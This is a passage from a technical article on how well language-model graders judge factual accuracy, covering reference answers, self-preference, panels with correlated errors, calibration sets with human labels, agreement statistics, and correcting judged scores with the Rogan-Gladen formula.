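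Under the matching-answers model, a grader would reject every right answer to the questions it gets wrong and accept some wrong ones, which would make kappa negative on those questions. The actual figures are slightly above zero. Real graders seem to recognize a few right answers that they failed to produce, though not enough to make their verdicts useful.

Some evaluators have the grader write its own answer first and then grade against it. This helped GPT-4o only on questions it had answered correctly. In a version of the test where it had to pick the correct response from a pair, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on those questions and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the ones it had answered incorrectly.

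A weak grader with good references can do better than a strong one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had kappas of 0.54 and 0.56 on its two groups of questions with human references. GPT-4o had kappas of 0.52 and 0.13 grading against its own answers. The groups don't match exactly because each grader got different questions wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same result for the full set of responses.

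People don't have to write the references from scratch. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers that people had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. Having people check a model's drafts may therefore be nearly as good as having them write the answers, and it is much cheaper. People do have to check the drafts, though. MT-Bench supplied GPT-4's answers as references for its 40 questions, and 15 of those answers had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. With deliberately wrong references, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the figure with no reference.

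Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the same question in three languages. They first tested each grader's knowledge of the task it was grading. Then they added the reference answer to the prompt, varied its position and counted how many verdicts changed. Without a reference, the graders tended to accept too many wrong answers. In some settings, adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts.

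That figure is the maximum, not a typical result. A reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, since graders can follow a false reference. Kranti and Vajjala therefore compared some of the verdicts with human labels and found that the changes generally brought the graders into closer agreement with those labels. They recommend grading a sample with references before relying on the same grader without them.

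### What a stronger grader can do

The graders in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and newer models know more. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen models on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. A program computed the right answers from records of 45,441 devices.

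Six versions of a question-answering system, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. One version answered from memory, four retrieved passages from papers in different ways, and one also queried the database of device records. Each grader marked every answer twice, once with the reference answer and once without it.

| Grader | Reference? | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | Youden's J | Judged accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
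|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.13 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 | 62.1% |

A stronger grader helps when there is no reference answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had a J of 0.58 without one, and the small models were barely better than guessing. But both small models did better with the reference than Claude did without it. This repeats the finding of Krumdick and colleagues with a current model.

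Without a reference, Claude rejected nearly a third of the right answers, but it also accepted enough wrong ones that its judged accuracy was only 2.6 points too high. When it saw the retrieved passages and database queries instead of the reference, its judged accuracy was 20.8%, almost exactly right, but its J stayed at 0.58. It saw at most eight passages, which can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of devices. When Han and colleagues had 300 random answers graded again without a reference, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, so repeating the grading would not have exposed the errors.

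Without a reference answer, both small graders ranked the worst of the six versions first. That version answered from memory and got 4.2% of its answers right. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that version's wrong answers, which implies that it marked at least 87% of all the version's answers correct.

Even Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the version that queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% from the versions that only retrieved text. As a result, it scored the database version at 66.4%, when 52.6% of that version's answers were right. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it caught some faults, such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

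These questions are an extreme case because no model could have memorized most of the answers, which depend on exactly which records are in the database. On well-known facts, a strong grader would lose much less accuracy by working without a reference. To estimate the loss, an evaluator can have the grader answer the questions itself, or at least a sample with verified answers, and count how many it gets right.

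Sometimes a grader's general knowledge doesn't help, because the answer is wrong only in relation to a particular text. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The tested system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A grader given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

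Kumar and colleagues compared three graders on a large set of statements labeled by whether a source supports them. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing. The best result without the source was 0.587, and the worst with it was 0.775. Graders unsurprisingly need the source, since the test measures support and not truth, but the results also show that paying for a better grader won't make up for leaving the source out.

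### Favoring its own answers

A model grading its own answers has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote them. In the matching-answers model, it gives itself 100% whatever its true accuracy, even with no bias toward its own writing. A grader might also prefer answers in its own style, which would be another source of inflated scores.

Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. This held on average for every type of reference they tried. The difference was especially large when the grader had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human reference reduced it. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024), graders with references showed no significant tendency to favor themselves. They also accurately graded responses to questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, as we would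 expect if graders rely on the reference instead of their own answer.

Not every study finds the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families that both wrote and graded answers to health questions in Indian languages. Neither family's graders rated their own family's answers noticeably higher than other graders did. But the ratings also covered qualities other than accuracy, such as clarity and helpfulness, so they are a weak test of whether a grader accepts false statements that models in its own family tend to make.

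An evaluator can partly distinguish a grader that shares a model's errors from one that responds to its wording by finding questions on which the grader's own model and an unrelated one gave the same wrong answer. If the grader accepts both answers, it probably shares the error, but if it accepts only its own model's version, it is more likely responding to the wording. Using a grader from another developer avoids the worst case, in which a model grades itself, but the HELM results show that models from different developers also share many errors.

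### Do several graders help?

If three graders are each right on 80% of the answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single grader. Panels such as the one in FACTS Grounding also reduce the effect of each grader's preference for its own output, but how much accuracy they add depends on how independent the graders' errors are.

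*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine graders from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the graders read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

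Kohli recorded which items each grader got wrong and calculated how strongly these records correlated for each pair of graders. A correlation of 1 means that two graders err on exactly the same items, and 0 means that one grader's errors give no information about the other's. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts the number of graders, *k*, and the average correlation, *r*, into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

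effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

This panel of nine graders has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding graders with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five graders give about 1.95 effective votes, so the last four add little.

All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The graders were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If their errors were independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. If an evaluator accepted every unanimous verdict and sent only the 681 disputed items to people, the 29 unanimous mistakes would remain in the results, and the evaluator could not tell them apart from the 290 correct ones by looking at the verdicts.

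The next table compares the majority vote with the best single grader on this test and three others. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how accurate the vote would have been if the graders had erred independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single grader | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
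| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by an insignificant 0.2 points. Giving more weight to accurate graders hardly helped. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Using graders from different developers didn't help much either, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined graders from different companies.

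Comparing a panel with the best grader is a demanding test, because an evaluator needs verified labels to know which grader is best. On MNLI, the nine graders were right on 67.5% of the items on average, so the panel beat a grader picked at random by 4.5 points. This is consistent with a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of small, varied models did better than single large graders on six datasets. Kohli points out that the study compared panels with the average grader, not the best one. An evaluator therefore has reason to use a panel unless they have verified labels, which would let them find the best grader and use it alone.

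None of these labels are verified facts. Whether one sentence follows from another is sometimes a matter of interpretation, so a grader can "err" by reading the instructions more strictly than most annotators do. The nine graders shared a habit of this kind, labeling too many pairs as contradictions. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the graders' shared errors, because the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The figure could be higher or lower on factual questions. An evaluator can calculate it with the same formula, and Kohli found that the estimate settles after about 200 labeled items.

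Graders built on different principles can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns only the probability of each permitted answer instead of writing text. They gave 84 items on which Jev was confidently wrong to three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. For Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

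Most of these items asked for ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and the human raters disagreed on most of the items that Jev got confidently wrong. These "errors" are therefore less clear-cut than a wrong date. They still suggest that an unusual design alone doesn't make a grader's errors independent.

Panels may be more useful when the graders have a reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* combined the verdicts of three graders with references and got a kappa of 0.79 with human labels, higher than the graders got separately. Combining probably helped because a grader with a correct reference errs mostly by misreading an answer, and different graders misread different answers. Without a reference, graders err because of what they learned in training, much of which they share.

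### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether agreement among graders is evidence that they are right, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Five graders and three people rated each answer on three criteria. One criterion, task quality, covered requirements that a rater could verify. The other two were linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, meaning made-up content. The table gives the average correlation between the ratings of two graders, of two people, and of a grader and a person.

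| Criterion | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On task quality, agreement between a grader and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. On the other two criteria, it was 66% and 58% as high, even though graders agreed with each other about as much as people did. Measuring only the agreement among graders would not have shown this difference.

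Averaging the graders' ratings helped more here than voting did in Kohli's tests. The researchers compared the average of two people's ratings with a third person's ratings and with the graders'. They report the results as angles. For task quality, these convert to correlations of roughly 0.49 for a single grader, 0.57 for two graders averaged and 0.55 for the third person, so two graders together matched people about as well as another person did. Averaging all five graders gave about 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the best single grader.

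On hallucinations, a single grader reached about 0.29, the average of all five reached 0.41, and the held-out person reached 0.44. The researchers extrapolate that no number of such graders would match the person, though the remaining gap would be only about 0.01. Averaging removed most of the gap on hallucinations but left a somewhat larger one on linguistic acceptability.

The low agreement on hallucinations is a bad sign for measuring factuality, because that criterion sounds closer to factuality than task quality does. The researchers class it as subjective, and the three people didn't agree much with each other about it either. Their ratings also aren't verified labels. Even on task quality, the correlation between two people was only 0.474, so a grader could agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be wrong about many answers.

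## Testing whether a grader's verdicts track truth

To find out whether a grader's verdicts are right, an evaluator must have people check a sample of the graded answers against sources, then compare the verified labels with the grader's verdicts. The sample, with both labels and verdicts attached, is a calibration set. Checking the answers is slow. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used more than 400 expert-hours to label 944 claims from AI-written research reports. Most audits therefore cover only a few hundred answers, and a badly chosen sample can make a poor grader look good.

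### Choosing the answers

The sample should come from the models and topics the evaluator plans to score, because a grader can be accurate on one model's answers and poor on another's. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.2 3B, once in a compressed version and once at full precision. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored each version's answers to 43 questions for correctness, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 matched the people's score on 18 of the compressed version's answers and 30 of the full version's. The people's average score was 0.19 points higher for the full version, while GPT-5.4's was only about 0.04 higher. An audit of the full version alone would have missed the grader's lower agreement with people on the compressed version. The test is small, and the two versions also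 ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause.

The sample also needs plenty of both true and false answers, since sensitivity depends only on the true ones and specificity only on the false ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 random answers will include about 10 false ones. A grader that catches 9 of those 10 could have a real specificity from about 60% to 98%. Even expert audits can have this problem. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), doctors labeled 54 claims as supported and 56 as not supported, but only 19 as contradicted. A grader that caught 17 of those 19 could have a real detection rate for contradicted claims from about 69% to 97%.

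The grader's verdicts are a useful guide to which answers are false before anyone labels them. For *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, a person labeled 200 free-form answers, 100 that the grader had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The sample was spread evenly over datasets and models.

The evaluator then has to reweight the balanced sample to match the full set of answers. Suppose a grader accepted 800 of 1,000 answers, and people check 100 of the accepted ones and 100 of the rejected ones. Each accepted answer in the sample represents eight answers, and each rejected one represents two.

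| | Sample of 200 | Scaled to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, true | 95 | 760 |
| Accepted, false | 5 | 40 |
| Rejected, true | 30 | 60 |
| Rejected, false | 70 | 140 |
| Agreement | 82.5% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 93% |
| Specificity | 93% | 78% |

This grader is good at accepting true answers and mediocre at catching false ones, but without scaling it seems to be the other way around. Amatya and colleagues likewise warn that the agreement in their VeriScore audit was measured on a balanced sample and is not the same as agreement on all claims.

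People should check the label used to compute the score. Many graders combine several decisions into one verdict, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of those decisions can be right while the way they are combined is wrong. The VeriScore audit, for example, compared each claim only with the evidence shown, so it couldn't detect true claims that the grader rejected because its search missed the supporting evidence.

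### Labeling the answers

Two people should independently label each answer as true, false or undecidable, and record the source they relied on. They shouldn't see the grader's verdict, because it could sway them. A third person should settle any disagreements. In the health study, two doctors labeled claims over several rounds, and a third independently decided the cases where they disagreed.

When two people label an answer differently, the reason determines what to do about it. If one of them missed a source, a third person can correct the label. If they applied different standards, for example to an answer that covers only half the question, the evaluator has to clarify the guidelines and have them relabel every similar answer. If good sources conflict, the answer is undecidable, and a majority vote would hide that.

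Forcing people to choose "true" or "false" for an undecidable answer would record a guess as a verified label. Suppose people find 140 of 200 answers true and 50 false, and can't decide on 10. The grader accepts 10 of the false answers and 6 of the undecidable ones. Without the undecidable answers, the grader's specificity is 80%. If the 6 it accepted are false and the 4 it rejected are true, specificity falls to 71%. If the 6 are true and the 4 are false, it rises to 81%. The evaluator should report this range along with the number of undecidable answers. If the range is too wide to be useful, the questions probably need rewriting.

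The labelers' agreement before adjudication is also worth reporting, because it gives some idea of how hard the task is. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna's labels with those of two people who used web access to check claims from AI-written biographies in three languages.

| Language | Claims | Two people agree | Grader and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% | 75.7% |
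| German | 71 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83.1% |

In German, the grader agreed with the two human labelers almost as often as they agreed with each other, but in English the gap was 12 points. The labelers spoke neither German nor Hindi and worked from machine translations, so a translation error would have misled them both. Their Hindi labels may therefore contain errors, even though the two labelers agreed on all of them.

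### What each statistic measures

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded models' answers against the agency's official replies. To check its grading, two of the researchers labeled GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, using the official replies and the relevant statutes. The table compares their labels with the grader's verdicts.

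| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The grader and the people agree on 88.3% of the answers, but accuracy is 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to the people, so the grader's score is almost 10 points too low. For any set of answers, the error in the score can't exceed the rate of disagreement, which is 11.7% here. The error comes close to that limit when most of the grader's mistakes go in one direction, and this grader wrongly rejected 12 answers for every one it wrongly accepted.

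The same four numbers give all the usual statistics.

| Statistic | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the grader and the people give the same verdict | 61.2 + 27.1 | 88.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | Share of correct answers accepted | 61.2 / 72.0 | 85% |
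| Specificity | Share of incorrect answers rejected | 27.1 / 28.0 | 97% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.850 + 0.968) / 2 | 0.91 |
| Youden's J | Share of a true gap between models that remains in their scores | 0.850 + 0.968 − 1 | 0.82 |

The 0.553 in the formula for kappa is the agreement expected if the grader accepted 62.1% of the answers at random and the people independently accepted 72.0% at random (0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280).

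Kappa is useful for comparing two labelers when neither is known to be right, but it depends on the proportion of answers that are true. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scores a model that is right 95% of the time. Agreement falls slightly, to 85.6%, while kappa drops from 0.74 to 0.35. The grader is no worse, but with so many true answers, chance alone would produce 78% agreement, which leaves less room for agreement to exceed chance.

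Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared graders with people on answers to 400 trivia questions. Some graders with high percent agreement gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human scores. The researchers preferred Scott's pi, which is like kappa but estimates chance agreement from the pooled verdict rates of the grader and the people. When pi was above 0.80, the grader's scores were within 5 points of the human ones. The fire-safety grader's pi is 0.74, so its 10-point error fits this pattern.

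Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right statistic for choosing a grader to compare models. Their reason follows from the equation for judged accuracy. Writing it out for two models and subtracting one from the other gives:

difference in judged accuracy = J × difference in true accuracy

When a grader's J is 0.82, a true gap of 10 points shows up as a measured gap of 8.2 points. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks graders in the same order, and some readers find its scale from 0 to 1 more familiar.

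Plain accuracy can favor the wrong grader when one class is rare. In one case, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Grader A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 of the others. Grader B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B was right more often (89.5% of responses against 84.7%), but its Youden's J was lower (0.49 against 0.61). A grader that flagged nothing would have been right on 91.7% of responses and had a J of zero. The same can happen with factuality when a model is nearly always right, because a grader that accepts everything will agree with people most of the time.

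Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Picking the grader with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, each simulated grader had the same error rates for every model, which is often not true of real graders.

J also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. For the fire-safety grader, the equation becomes:

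judged accuracy = 0.032 + 0.818 × true accuracy

A model's judged score equals its true accuracy when that accuracy is about 18%. Above that point, the grader underestimates accuracy, and the error grows as accuracy rises. Evaluators therefore need to publish sensitivity and specificity as well as Youden's J. They can also use these two rates to correct a judged score.

Reading the grader's mistakes also helps. Chae and colleagues found that their grader often rejected answers that gave more detail than a brief official reply. It also rejected some that were true but not specific enough. The grading prompt asked for answers that were "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive", so the grader may have followed its instructions in some of these cases while the people applied a looser standard. A model that writes shorter or longer answers might have a different share of them wrongly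 rejected. Chae and colleagues used the grader to compare five models but checked it only on GPT-4o's answers, so its 85% sensitivity may not hold for the other four.

### When the human labels are wrong

Errors in the labels make a grader look worse than it is, especially on whichever class is rarer. Suppose a perfect grader scores 1,000 answers, of which 900 are true, and people mislabel a random 5%. They label 45 true answers as false and 5 false ones as true. Of the 140 answers labeled false, the grader rejects only the 95 that are actually false, so its specificity appears to be 68% when it is 100%. Its sensitivity still appears to be 99%.

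How many labels are wrong depends heavily on the task. For Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions, three people agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Huang and colleagues set a much harder task, asking PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on the specialists' own research areas. Among these claims they hid some with known answers, which were either sentences with a planted error or narrow claims the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

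The expert labelers labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of the 143 claims contained a planted error, calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Checking such a claim can take hours, so this figure doesn't apply to facts that are quick to check, such as birth dates. But it shows that expertise alone doesn't make a label reliable, and that hiding claims with known answers in the batch is a good way to measure the labelers' error rate.

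Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists an AI agent's verdicts and evidence and let them revise their labels. In the first round, the specialists corrected 22.4% of the labels on the hidden claims and changed 2.8% from right to wrong, which raised their accuracy to 80.4%. After two more rounds with stronger agents, their accuracy was 90.9%. Evidence from a model can help people more than it misleads them. In an audit, people should label the answers blind before they see this evidence, and the evaluator should keep both sets of labels.

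Revising only the disputed labels leaves shared errors in place. In that first round, the specialist and the agent were both wrong on about 11% of the hidden claims and stayed wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* has a similar gap. On 128,613 questions with a fixed set of answers, its grader disagreed with a string-matching program 2,682 times. A person checked 150 of these disagreements and found the grader right in 91.3% of them. The study uses this result to estimate an error rate of 0.18%. That estimate leaves out every answer that the grader and the program both got wrong, so someone should also check a sample of the agreements.

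The choice of human raters can matter more than their individual mistakes. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5. A grader built on Qwen2.5-32B scored the same summaries. Across four criteria, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Researchers who had used only one of the panels would have judged the grader either fairly good or useless, depending on the panel.

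A better grader would not have agreed more with the crowdworkers. As Narayanan used larger models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader did.

The crowdworkers weren't rating at random either, since each one's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they didn't help compare systems. Their high agreement would have misled an evaluator who took it as a sign that the labels were reliable. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts saw each other's scores in a second round, so the panels differed in procedure as well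 as expertise. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of graders, and its labels are ratings of quality, not verified facts. People who check each answer against a source have less room to differ in this way, but an audit should still state who they were and what they consulted.

### Why validation may not carry over

A grader that performs well on one dataset may fail on another that seems to test the same thing. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers that judge whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in an answer. Most were small programs rather than prompted language models. The researchers measured each scorer's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one (0.5 for guessing).

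An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, was the best scorer on short claims from the AttributedQA dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90. On long answers from the LFQA dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.53, while that of BERTScore, a similarity measure, rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Answer length doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the entailment model was best again on a third dataset with long answers.

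Ding and colleagues then tried choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets. On the dataset left out, this choice fell short of the best available scorer by 0.172 on average. Always using MiniCheck, a model built for checking support, fell short by only 0.044. A prompted language model avoided the collapse on LFQA but wasn't the best on every dataset, so it too would need validation on the new data.

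One likely reason for such failures is that a grader's specificity depends on the kinds of mistakes in the answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a grader, caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones. If 90% of a model's errors were wrong names and the rest were incomplete answers, specificity would be about 92%. With an even split, it would be 66%. J therefore changes with the mix of errors, even though it doesn't change with the share of true answers. A new model, topic, language or answer length can alter that mix, so each needs at least a small new audit.

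### Corrupting correct answers

An evaluator can also make false answers on purpose, which avoids most of the labeling. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 questions from Google users, each with a long reference answer. A model paraphrased each answer, and a program picked out its names, dates, quantities and other details. The model then falsified more of these details at each of four levels, which gave five versions per question. A sound factuality score should fall at every level.

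The table shows two correlations between the level of corruption and the score. Pearson's measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Kendall's measures how well the score puts the versions in the right order. A perfect result is −1. The claim-based metrics split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them, while the direct graders score the whole answer against the reference.

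| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-based (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim-based, with an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim-based, with an entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Direct grader | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Direct grader | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct grader | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

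The claim-based metrics did better than all six direct graders, including the three not shown. The claim-based metric is still ahead in the fairest comparison, which is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B. The RAGAS score fell from about 1 for the paraphrase to about 0.2 at the highest level, close to the share of details left intact.

But the test suits claim-based metrics, because it falsifies a similar number of details at each level and these metrics count details. For example, one question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first three levels change dates and other particulars, and only the fourth replaces "British rule" with "Spanish rule". A grader that mainly judges whether the question has been answered would be right to give the last version its largest penalty, but this would worsen its Pearson correlation. The direct graders were also fairly small models,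 and the researchers didn't test having them reason first.

Like false claims generated from a database, these planted errors may be easier to detect than a model's own errors, which a grader with similar training may believe. Gharsallah and colleagues had two people compare the corrupted answers with versions written by an expert, and in 82.5% of the pairs neither version was judged better. This supports the claim that the model corrupts answers about as well as a person does, but it doesn't show that the corruptions resemble natural mistakes. The two people also agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

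Failing a corruption test is therefore strong evidence against a grader, while passing is only modest evidence in its favor. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier test, FBI, in which graders on average missed more than half of the planted drops in quality. Their own test didn't include harmless edits, a gap they acknowledge. Adding empty sentences such as "the document discusses" can raise some entailment models' scores, so an evaluator should also check that the score doesn't change when an edit leaves the facts the same.

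### Dummy answers

Thakur and colleagues used an even simpler test in 2024. They gave the grader four dummy answers to each trivia question: a reference answer copied word for word, "Yes", "Sure", and the question itself. The grader should accept the first and reject the rest, so nobody has to label the answers.

Most graders correctly rejected an answer that only repeated the question, but several accepted "Yes" or "Sure", and some rejected copies of the reference answer. Llama-2 70B made many of these mistakes despite fairly high agreement with people on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a grader given an irrelevant answer may evaluate the reference instead, though they didn't test this.

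These graders are old, and a current one should pass easily. The test is still worth running because it takes minutes and can catch a broken set-up, such as a prompt with the answer and reference fields swapped or a program that misreads the verdicts. Passing is weak evidence of accuracy, since real wrong answers are usually names or dates of the type the question asks for. "Yes" is also a poor dummy answer to yes-or-no questions, where it may be correct. The swapped-reference test is more demanding and takes little more effort, but it only checks whether a grader follows its reference, which may itself be false.

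### Screening graders with no labels

Some evaluators start with no verified labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks to narrow down the candidate graders before experts spend time on them. They tried the checks on five graders of an AI coach for dental hygiene students.

The researchers first looked for missing, duplicated or constant scores. Next they checked whether each locally run grader was as similar to two commercial graders as those two were to each other. They then looked for signs that a grader favored its own model family, and finally tested whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on the grader. They found that one version had cut-off responses, which had distorted its scores, and that one commercial grader reported hallucinations that no other grader reported.

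Without labels, nobody can tell whether that grader was wrong or was the only one to notice real errors. The similarity check is also easier to pass with a smaller sample, because a grader passes if the data show no clear difference from the commercial pair. DeShong and colleagues say that their checks don't validate a grader's accuracy, and that only independent grading by experts can show whether its scores track expert judgment. They had not yet taken that step.

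Two strong models are not a reliable substitute for the experts. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items from their datasets. The two models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, and the researchers considered the models' labels usable as supporting evidence only on the dataset with the shortest and simplest answers.

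## Correcting a judged score and comparing models

An evaluator who has estimated a grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set can work backward from a judged score to true accuracy. The judged accuracy *p* adds up the true and the false answers that the grader accepts, so with θ for true accuracy:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Gathering the terms in θ gives a straight line whose slope is Youden's J:

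*p* = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

A model that got everything wrong would still score 1 − specificity. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. A model with a true accuracy of 0.40 gets a judged score of 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, and one with a true accuracy of 0.60 gets 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points. The correction subtracts 0.30 from each score and divides by 0.6, which recovers 0.40 and 0.60. This grader's scores are too high for any model below 75% accuracy and too low for any model above it.

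The formula can return impossible values. If the same grader accepted only 25% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy would be −8%. Even a model that is always wrong should score about 30% with this grader, so either the 25% score is low by chance or the specificity of 0.7 doesn't apply to this model. Rounding the result up to zero would hide this problem.

SimpleQA's grader returns three verdicts instead of two. The same approach works with a three-by-three table of how often each kind of answer receives each verdict, but there are more error rates to estimate, and people have to label enough answers of every kind.

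### How many labels a correction needs

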